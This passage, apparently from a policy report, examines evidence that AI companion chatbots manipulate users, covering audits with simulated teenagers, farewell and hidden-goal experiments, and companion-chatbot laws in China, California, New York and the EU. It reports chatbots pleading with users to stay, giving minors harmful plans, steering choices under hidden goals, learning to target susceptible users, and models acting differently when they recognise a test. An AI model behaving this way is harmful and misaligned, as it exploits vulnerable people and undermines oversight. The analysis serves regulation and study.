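| User retention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 42% | 41% |
| Agreement with people on user retention (kappa) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

All three labellers found user retention in the great majority of Llama 3 70B's replies, so that result is solid. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much less certain. The lowest figure comes from Claude's own labels, which may have been too lenient, although Claude also flagged fewer replies from the other models.

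Three people checked a sample of 1,680 examples. Their overall agreement with the AI labellers was good, with kappas from 0.70 to 0.75, but it was worse in some categories. For sycophancy, Gemini agreed with people on 89% of the examples, yet the kappa was only 0.27.

An authority could not simply treat the 77% figure for user retention as a rate of illegal manipulation. In many of these prompts, a lonely user asks for a friend, so a warm reply gives them what they requested. A plea to stay after a user says goodbye is better evidence of manipulation because the user has said they want to leave. Kran and colleagues also wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

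### Testers posing as minors

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an audit of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. They used 20 prepared prompts on each of three topics, which were self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse (Vilcarino 2025, Education Week). The group classified 638 of 1,200 responses, or 53%, as harmful (Altiorem's *Fake friend*). The Associated Press reviewed some of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned the supposed teenagers but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury (PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*).

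In the audit, 47% of the harmful responses included personalised suggestions that encouraged the user to continue. This finding gets less attention than the dangerous advice, but it is more relevant here because advice can be dangerous without being manipulative. The audit had two weaknesses. The 1,200 responses came from only 60 prompts, and the researchers collected them through OpenAI's interface for software developers, so they did not test any protections that exist only in the ChatGPT app.

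In a later audit with CNN, the Center tested ten chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected 720 responses across 18 scenarios about planning violent attacks. The chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of the responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. This is strong evidence that safeguards for children were missing, and the Irish accounts make it more useful to European authorities. But the audit had no matching adult accounts, so it cannot show that the chatbots treated children worse than adults.

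Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises parents, and a Stanford laboratory tested the chatbots Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. CSBA, an association of Californian school boards, reports in *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors* that the chatbots readily supported teenagers who wanted to drop out of school, ignore their parents or move out without a plan. Encouraging a teenager to ignore their parents comes close to exploitation, because it can leave the teenager more dependent on the chatbot.

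Longer conversations can reveal problems that single questions miss. *Teens are turning to AI for support* describes tests in which chatbots responded well to explicit statements such as "I want to die" but less reliably as conversations went on. One chatbot recommended products to a teenager who wanted to cover self-harm scars for swimming practice.

### Whether chatbots treat vulnerable users differently

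A chatbot could treat most people well and exploit only a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few gullible or dependent users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits.

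Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Adding ordinary safety training improved some test scores but did little to reduce the targeting.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward harmful replies. It therefore shows that targeting can develop without anyone intending it, but not that it occurs in any commercial chatbot. In a random sample of 200 users like these, only about four would be susceptible, so auditors need to include vulnerable users deliberately.

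Later research on real conversations partly supports the concern. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such effects. A company that trains its chatbot on these ratings could therefore reward harmful replies, as in the 2024 experiment. The researchers did not show that Claude had learned to target susceptible people.

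Several audits from 2026 directly compare how chatbots behave with different simulated users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and fear of abandonment, with six user aims, such as seeking closeness to the chatbot. It simulated three conversations for each combination with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. The chatbots' behaviour was more concerning with the vulnerable users than with psychologically healthy ones who had the same aims, and it generally got worse as conversations continued.

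This shows that vulnerable users face a greater risk, but not necessarily that the chatbots single them out, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone will do more damage when a user has delusions. The simulated users were also instructed to provoke unsafe replies. A company could also point out that one of the study's leaders works for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot and was not among the companies tested.

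Mock and colleagues tested how a simulated teenager's refusal of outside help affected chatbots' behavior. When a chatbot suggested getting help from someone else, they copied the conversation and had the teenager accept the suggestion in one version and decline it in the other. The chatbots were 17.6 percentage points more likely to fail the criterion on emotional dependence after a refusal than after an acceptance. This matters because teenagers who refuse other help may be the ones most at risk of depending on a chatbot.

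The researchers then repeated the tests with an added instruction that told the chatbots the user was between 13 and 17 and asked them to prioritise safety and avoid emotional dependence. The effect of refusing help shrank to 1.6 points. Across 18 chatbots, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. These rates count a scenario as failed if any version of it failed, so the rate for single conversations is lower. The drop still suggests that companies can reduce the problem with a simple instruction, at least when they know a user's age. Even with the instruction, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant scenarios.

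The most direct comparison of how models treat teenagers and adults is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which covers 48,540 conversations with ten models, using matched scenarios for the two age groups. Overall, the models avoided harmful behaviour slightly more often with teenagers, by 2.7 points. But on three criteria for responding healthily to emotional dependence, they succeeded in 58.9% of conversations with teenagers and 66.7% with adults.

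That second gap is weak evidence, because it is a difference of only seven conversations out of 90 per age group (three criteria, three scenarios for each and ten models). The models' results did not clearly differ by age group on the twelve criteria for avoiding behaviour that fosters dependence. The results therefore do not show that these models target teenagers' emotions.

The audits contain clear examples of the conduct. One simulated user complained that their sister had not listened and asked Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better. Gemini first distinguished itself from a human, but when pressed, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

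### What an audit can and cannot prove

A well-designed audit can prove that a system uses a technique, how often it does so under the test conditions, and whether it does so more often with a particular group. It can also reveal what influences the system's behavior. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, its later replies were also less concerning, and the difference was still measurable five exchanges later.

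A chatbot's failure rate in a test may be far from its rate in ordinary use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading their failure rates as real-world frequencies, because their scenarios are stress tests. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations found that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of them. Such a test shows how a chatbot behaves under pressure that many real users never apply.

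An audit with simulated users cannot prove that real people changed their behaviour or suffered harm, since a simulated teenager cannot lose sleep. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues more generally that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, so testing whether it succeeds requires studies with human participants. An audit can still show which messages those studies should test. If a law requires proof only that a safeguard is missing, an audit may be enough without such studies.

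### Objections a company would raise

Companies are most likely to object that real users do not write like the simulated ones, which is often a fair criticism. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study with child-safety experts, notes that artificial prompts meant to come from children often sound like adults. Expert checks help. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated the conversations' realism at an average of 4.15 out of 5 and considered only 1% clearly artificial. Clinicians also checked the simulated teenagers in the Mock audit, but no actual teenagers did.

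The best approach is to use real conversations. Testers can base their prompts on messages from real users, as Zhou and colleagues did, or an authority can ask the company for a sample of its logs. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, showed that a company can search a very large number of conversations while protecting users' privacy. Comparing test results with real conversations is also useful because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

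A company may also object to the use of an AI model as the labeller. The choice of labeller can matter a great deal, as the 16-point spread between the three labellers in the dark pattern benchmark shows. But human labels are not necessarily better. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians' ratings correlated slightly better with the AI labeller's (0.49) than with each other's (0.41). Neither figure is close to a perfect correlation of 1, perhaps because "concerning behaviour" is too vague to rate consistently.

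High overall agreement can hide this problem. Mock and colleagues report that their AI labeller matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of those cases were about whether a criterion applied. Where one did apply, agreement on the chatbot's performance was only moderate. An authority can avoid much of the dispute by choosing a narrow definition and having people label the replies that its case depends on. De Freitas and colleagues sorted 1,200 replies by hand, a manageable number for an investigation of one app.

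Random variation is easier to deal with. An authority can repeat each conversation, publish the range of results and base its case on the lower end of that range. It should also test the labelling by repeating it. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had the same AI labeller judge 240 conversations three times, it gave the same answer all three times for only 82.5% of them.

A company may argue that the testers examined the underlying model rather than the product people use. This objection applies to most of the large audits, which used developers' interfaces and so missed the apps' own instructions, filters and memory. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, show how to test the product itself. They installed Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky on newly reset phones and followed a script from registration to cancelling a paid subscription. They recorded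 which notifications arrived after 4 and 25 hours away from the app.

Two researchers independently examined each app after the registration stage. They found 87 cases in which an app manipulated how it presented information, for example through misleading claims, and disagreed about only four. This approach covers far fewer conversations than an automated audit, but a company can hardly dismiss screen recordings of its own app. An authority could use automated tests to measure how often a behavior occurs and screen recordings to confirm that it occurs in the product.

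Finally, the company may have replaced the version that the authority tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models generally behaved better than older ones from the same developer, except for xAI's Grok, so an audit can quickly stop reflecting how the current product behaves. It is still evidence of what the company offered at the time. Italy's data protection authority, for example, judged Replika as it had been more than two years before the decision.

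Testers need to save complete conversations, with the date, app version, account settings and the user's stated age. They should repeat the test after every major update. If the app has stopped using guilt-inducing farewells, the authority can use the old logs to support a fine for the earlier period, and the new results to help decide whether it still needs to order a change.

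## Experiments that measure the effect on people

An audit using simulated teenagers can show that an app sends messages pleading with them to stay, but not whether a real teenager would have logged off without those messages. An authority needs some evidence of this effect on real users to establish material distortion under the AI Act.

The plea's effect on the fifteen-year-old in the bedtime conversation is the difference between what they did after it and what they would have done after a neutral reply. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so a randomised experiment compares groups of people instead. If researchers randomly choose who receives the plea and who gets a neutral reply, the two groups will on average be equally lonely, tired and fond of chatbots, even if nobody has measured these traits. The behaviour of the neutral-reply group then shows what the other group would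 probably have done without the plea.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants talked with an AI assistant about a purchase. Participants who talked with a manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% for those who talked with a neutral one. Without the comparison group, the 61.4% figure would considerably overstate the effect of the manipulation, which was about 33 percentage points.

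Because such a difference is an average, it does not show which participants would have chosen well without the manipulation. It is therefore more useful for judging a practice aimed at a group than for explaining what happened to one teenager.

Experiments on manipulation also measure whether people make a different choice, use an app for longer, or suffer harm to their health or finances. These outcomes are easy to confuse. An extra minute in an app is a change in behaviour, but it hardly harms anyone by itself.

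### Longer use after a goodbye

The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is the clearest demonstration that manipulative farewells can prolong use. All five manipulative farewells it tested took their wording from the team's audit of real apps. In the audit, 34% of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, the most common tactic. In another 13%, the chatbot acted as if the user could not leave without its permission, for example by pretending to grab the user's arm.

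All five farewells kept the 1,161 participants in the chat longer than a neutral one did. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations) was 0.38 for the plea from the bedtime conversation and 1.02 for the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. People sent an average of 3.6 messages after the hint and 0.23 after the neutral farewell.

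The hint worked by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative farewells, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because an angry reply is quick to write. Other people replied politely. One participant, whose chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

In a second experiment, 1,160 American adults talked with the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The hint, which appeals to curiosity, worked about equally well in both groups. This partly answers the objection that people in experiments barely know the chatbot. But the researchers did not repeat the test with the plea, which might depend much more on a long relationship.

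In a third experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of the farewells. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using such an app averaged 70 after the plea, 46 after a neutral farewell and 43 after the hint. The hint, which had kept people longest, therefore put them off no more than a neutral farewell did, so an authority that relies on complaints could easily miss it.

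The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers told people when to say goodbye and gave them three messages to choose from. Some participants may not have wanted to leave, in which case staying a little longer did not override a decision of their own. But the participants were paid to complete a task and had reason to finish quickly, which could make the effect look smaller than it is in daily life. The researchers measured at most the next ten minutes, so they have no data on whether anyone slept less, felt worse or came back the next day.

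### Choices made with a manipulative assistant

Sabour and colleagues studied choices instead of time. Their 233 adult participants each considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had four options, one of them clearly the best. The harmful options for purchases included a product that might not exist and one with a low initial price but ongoing subscription fees. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again.

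One assistant was neutral, the second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. The effect on purchases was similar in size. The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

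These effects are large, but their exact size is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would reduce the gap to 26.5 points. The main comparison also treats each person's three decisions as independent, although decisions by the same person tend to be similar. This makes the result look more precise than it is, but a gap this wide would probably remain in a stricter analysis.

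Even the assistant without the list of tactics had the participants' personality test results, received points for steering them toward bad choices, and had instructions to consider their vulnerabilities, so the results don't show that every assistant with a sales target is equally dangerous. Participants were also spending imaginary money. Still, in the purchasing scenarios, 87% of those who used the assistant without the list considered it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

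Google DeepMind tested effects on people's choices on a much larger scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one position. In one group, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with arguments for one side.

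In the investment experiments, people who talked with the model changed their minds more often than those who read the cards, and were more willing to stake part of a small bonus on their choice. The model also changed opinions on public policy, but it was least successful with supplements. In one supplement comparison, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

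The cards are a weak comparison for a legal case about manipulation, because people may have responded to the model because it answered their questions, which is ordinary persuasion. Comparing the two groups that used the model is more informative. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics with instructions to use them and 8.8% without, yet the two versions changed people's opinions and behaviour about equally often. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change, but the model may have used them more on people who resisted.

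An authority therefore cannot measure the effect of manipulative messages by counting them in an audit. Both this research and the experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggest that the authority should also look for a hidden goal that conflicts with the user's interests. A company's instructions to its chatbot could be good evidence of such a goal.

Results also varied by country, and those in India differed from the British and American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. This supports a company's objection to American evidence in a European case, although the British and American results were more alike.

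### Month-long trials of loneliness and health

Longer trials come closer to measuring the harm that the AI Act requires for its ban to apply. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with negative consequences.

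The engaging voice increased average use to 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. But at the same length of daily use, people with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The differences were tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and about 0.1 points on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. These results are also less reliable than ordinary randomised results, because the voice affected how long people talked, and adjusting for that time partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

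Participants who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. This does not establish that heavy use made them lonely, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone who had a bad month may have talked more because of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was better or worse than none.

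A smaller trial did include such a group. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason not to assume that companions are unusually addictive. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time.

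The best evidence on the difference between attachment and harm comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted a language model's internal calculations to create five versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking". These ranged from a cold, formal version to one that expressed emotions, joked and claimed personal experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, and the participants talked with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

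People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. On 100-point scales, they were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, than people who used the colder versions. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, so an authority should not assume that the warmest chatbot has the greatest effect.

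Kirk and colleagues also identified people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They estimate that one more person will develop this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional topics. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, although the "harm" here is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not an illness.

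The trial found that the warmer versions had no discernible effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers think the emotional conversations may have replaced something better rather than doing direct damage.

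The narrow interval is strong evidence against a substantial average effect within a month, but much weaker evidence about effects on a small vulnerable minority. If a chatbot worsened the outcome for 1 person in 100 by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is well inside the interval.

The table compares the main experiments. The last three measured health or something close to it, but none established harm that would clearly meet the AI Act's threshold. None measured financial losses beyond small experimental stakes.

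| Study | Comparison | Changed choice | Longer use | Harm to health or finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Manipulative or neutral farewell, one conversation | Not measured separately | Yes, 42 to 98 seconds on average instead of 16 | Not measured |
| Sabour and colleagues | Manipulative or neutral assistant, hypothetical decisions | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | AI with a hidden goal or printed arguments | Yes, especially on investments | Not measured | Not measured |
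| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, four weeks | Not measured | Yes, up to 1.8 minutes more a day | Tiny differences in loneliness and dependence |
| 21-day trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | AI companion or word games | Not reported | Word games more habit-forming | No overall effect on loneliness or social health |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder AI, four weeks | More interest in future AI companionship | Researchers fixed the schedule | No discernible effect of warmth on health |

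### Teenagers and the ethical limits of testing

These experiments mostly involved adults from the general population, not the vulnerable groups that point (b) of the AI Act protects. Researchers have good reasons to exclude many vulnerable people. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness because being manipulated might distress them. Google DeepMind kept any possible harm in its experiments below the AI Act's threshold of significant harm, because deliberately causing participants real harm would be indefensible. It left the study of vulnerable people and companionship to future research.

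The stronger the reason to suspect that a chatbot seriously harms lonely children, the harder it is to justify assigning lonely children to use it. This is a problem for enforcement because a company could point out that no randomised trial has shown such harm. Part of the reason is that an ethics committee should refuse to approve the most direct trial.

Researchers can study a milder version of the question. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two chatbot conversations about a student whose ideas classmates had ignored. One chatbot was warm and promised always to be there, while the other was supportive but mentioned that AI has no feelings. Participants did not have to use either chatbot themselves.

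Among participants who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 67% of adolescents and 53% of parents chose the warm one. Adolescents felt emotionally closer to it than to the other chatbot (3.6 versus 2.8 out of 5), but did not find it significantly more helpful. Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the other, by about half a standard deviation or slightly more.

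Every adolescent rated both chatbots in random order, so the difference in closeness is close to a randomised result. The connection with anxiety is a correlation. It suggests that a warm style is especially attractive to vulnerable adolescents, which would help an authority argue that a company could foresee whom the style would affect. But Kim and colleagues measured what adolescents liked after reading two short transcripts, not use, dependence or harm.

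Researchers can also protect people in trials that involve real use. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants continuously. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data and received $100 each, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). When an experiment depends on deception, researchers can explain everything afterwards, including which options would have been harmful, as Sabour and colleagues did. Consent is harder with children, and an explanation after a month may not undo an attachment to the AI.

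A less risky design would start with people who already use a companion app and give half of them a version without the suspected manipulation. Nobody would face more pressure than before, but the other half would still use the original version, so the researchers would need to watch for distress and be ready to stop early. An authority might also reasonably ask why the company should not remove the suspected manipulation for everyone.

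### Companies' experiments and other substitutes

Companies already run A/B tests on their users, and a provider could use one to measure whether a clingy farewell message keeps people in the app. An authority that obtains the results gets a randomised comparison of real users, including vulnerable ones, without exposing anyone else to the tactic. TikTok's use of a control group for its rabbit-hole protections may be an example of such a test.

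This works only if the company assigned people at random, recorded the right outcome, and kept the complete results, including those for users who left. Product experiments usually measure clicks, minutes and subscriptions, which are good evidence of longer use but not of depression. Use between midnight and five in the morning may be the closest thing to a health measure in the logs. Short tests can also mislead. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm chatbot faded over a month while attachment grew, and a three-day test would miss both changes.

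If a company launched a feature in one country before another, an authority can estimate the feature's effect by comparing how use changed in the two countries. Suppose that teenagers' average night-time use rises from 30 to 40 minutes in the first country after the launch, and from 28 to 33 minutes in the second, which does not yet have the feature. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 5 minutes. This calculation assumes that, without the feature, use would have grown by the same amount in both countries. That assumption could fail if only one country had school holidays or an advertising campaign, or if the company launched first where it expected the feature to be most popular. An authority should check whether use followed similar trends in both countries for several months before the launch.

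The withdrawal of a feature offers a similar opportunity, but the results are harder to interpret. De Freitas and colleagues mention grief-like reactions after Replika removed sexual role play. These reactions are evidence of attachment, but they do not show that the feature had harmed users, since people also grieve for things that were good for them. To estimate the feature's effect from its removal, researchers have to assume that nothing else changed at the same time and that losing the feature has the opposite effect of gaining it. The second assumption is doubtful for a companion, at least in the first weeks. Measurements several months later would be more useful, if somebody had also measured the users before the change.

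Researchers can also follow people who already use an app. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Following users of a real companion app for a year is much closer to the bedtime example than studying a 15-minute chat.

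But 63% of the participants dropped out. Some may have ignored the second survey because they had become very unhappy, and others because they felt fine and lost interest. The researchers adjusted the results statistically, using estimates of how likely each person was to return, but this works only if their model of who returned is roughly right. Because they did not randomly assign people to heavy or light use, they must also assume that they measured every important difference between the two groups. A bereavement during the year, for example, could both lower someone's well-being and make them talk to a chatbot more.

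A single survey is even weaker evidence. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) links heavier chatbot use to fewer social contacts, but acknowledges that people may either withdraw from others because of the chatbot or turn to it because they are already isolated.

Personal accounts cannot settle this either, but they can suggest what a trial should measure. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions. The posts describe comfort and self-discovery as well as dependence and trouble at school. People with strong experiences are probably more likely to post. Some users felt guilty or obliged towards a companion even though they knew it was artificial. Guilt did not keep people talking in the farewell experiment, but given these accounts, a longer trial should test this again.

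## Laws that ban named design features

When a law bans a specific design feature or requires a specific safeguard, inspectors only have to check whether it is there, which spares the authority much of the work of proving exploitation. The EU's consumer law blacklist already works this way, so the Dutch authority could use dated recordings of Fortnite's shop to prove that its countdown timers were false. China, California and New York now have such rules for companion chatbots, and the European Commission proposed two laws containing such rules in September and November 2026.

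Most of these laws combine specific rules with open standards. Two inspectors would apply a rule like "show a notice every three hours" in much the same way, but somebody has to decide what a standard like "do not create emotional dependence" means in each case.

### China's rules on human-like AI

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published interim measures on human-like AI services. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. They cover AI that simulates human personality and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour,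 trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits.

This is an open standard, because an authority would have to decide whether a message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" could trigger an extreme emotional response in a fifteen-year-old. But the authority would apparently not have to show that any child changed a decision or suffered serious harm, so the threshold is much lower than in the EU's AI Act.

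The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published for comment in December 2025 also contained requirements that are easier to check. It would require services to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, offer a special mode for minors, and get a guardian's consent before providing a minor with emotional companionship. Companies would have to help older users name an emergency contact and could not offer them a chatbot that imitated a relative. The draft also banned emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and services designed to induce dependence.

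One rule in the draft, which fits the bedtime conversation almost exactly, barred companies from obstructing users who wanted to leave and required them to end the conversation promptly when a user asked, by button or in words. An inspector could test this by typing goodbye in a few hundred conversations. The measures now in force may differ from the draft on any of these points.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps after the rules came in, and users lost their virtual partners, according to Euronews' *Nuove regole sull'IA privano gli utenti cinesi dei loro partner virtuali* (10 August 2026). No European case about a chatbot has changed the market that quickly, except perhaps Italy's emergency block on Replika. The withdrawals do not show that the apps were illegal, because all three companies have much larger businesses to protect and may have decided that a companion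 app was not worth the legal risk.

It is also unclear whether users are better off without a warm chatbot. In the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots had no discernible average effect on mental health, so there is little reason to expect most adults to benefit from losing one. Badly dependent users might benefit later, but they are also the most likely to suffer from a sudden withdrawal.

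### The companion chatbot laws in California and New York

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to *SB 243*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, companies must disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A company could argue that nobody who downloads an app advertising AI friends is misled. But if it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI whether or not the minor would otherwise be misled. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must repeat this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

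An investigator can easily check for the reminders by registering as a fifteen-year-old. But the requirement applies only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks for users' ages may be able to say that it did not know.

The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, the company must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. An inspector can read the published details on the website and send test messages to see whether the referral appears. It is much harder to judge whether the protocol works with an unhappy teenager who never mentions suicide directly.

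Injured users can sue for an injunction, damages and legal fees, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. If a user known to be fifteen chatted for more than three hours on 40 evenings without a reminder, and a court counted each evening as a separate violation, the damages would be $40,000 at the statutory minimum of $1,000 per violation. But the teenager would first have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury, which brings back much of the difficulty that a specific rule is supposed to remove.

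An earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The enacted law includes neither provision, although these came closest to covering the conduct in the bedtime conversation. Under the enacted law, a chatbot can beg a fifteen-year-old to stay if it displays the required notices, and the extra forty minutes would normally be over before the first reminder was due.

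New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mondaq. It is shorter than California's and in some ways easier to enforce. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires companies to notify every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the beginning of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. This duty applies whether or not the company knows the user's age and whether or not anyone was misled. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1701* also requires companies to have a protocol for detecting and addressing expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

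The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek court orders and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An injured user cannot sue under it. In November 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul notified AI companion companies by letter that the requirements were in effect.

These notices may not protect people much. TikTok's time-limit tool barely reduced teenagers' use, and some users of companion apps feel guilty towards a chatbot they know is artificial. The crisis protocols are more promising because they could affect what a chatbot writes when a user is in the most danger.

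New York legislators have also considered a stricter bill, the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (S9051). It would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors instead of adding notices to them.

Even fairly specific laws can have uncertain limits. Before SB 243 became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the bill might apply to a hotel's virtual concierge designed to be so likeable that guests kept talking to it. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, but a concierge that also acts as a friend might not qualify.

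### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. This would let the Commission enforce consumer law itself in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules cannot be enforced yet. Parliament and the Council have not taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

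Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would prohibit any business from designing an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would fill gaps in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has similar wording but a much narrower scope. The DFA would also add ten dark patterns to the blacklist. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

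The list also includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The chatbot's plea resembles the second, because the teenager has decided to go to bed and the chatbot tries to change that decision. A company could reply that one plea is not a repeated attempt, or that a chatbot's words are not part of an interface, but legislators could settle both points by adding a sentence to the law.

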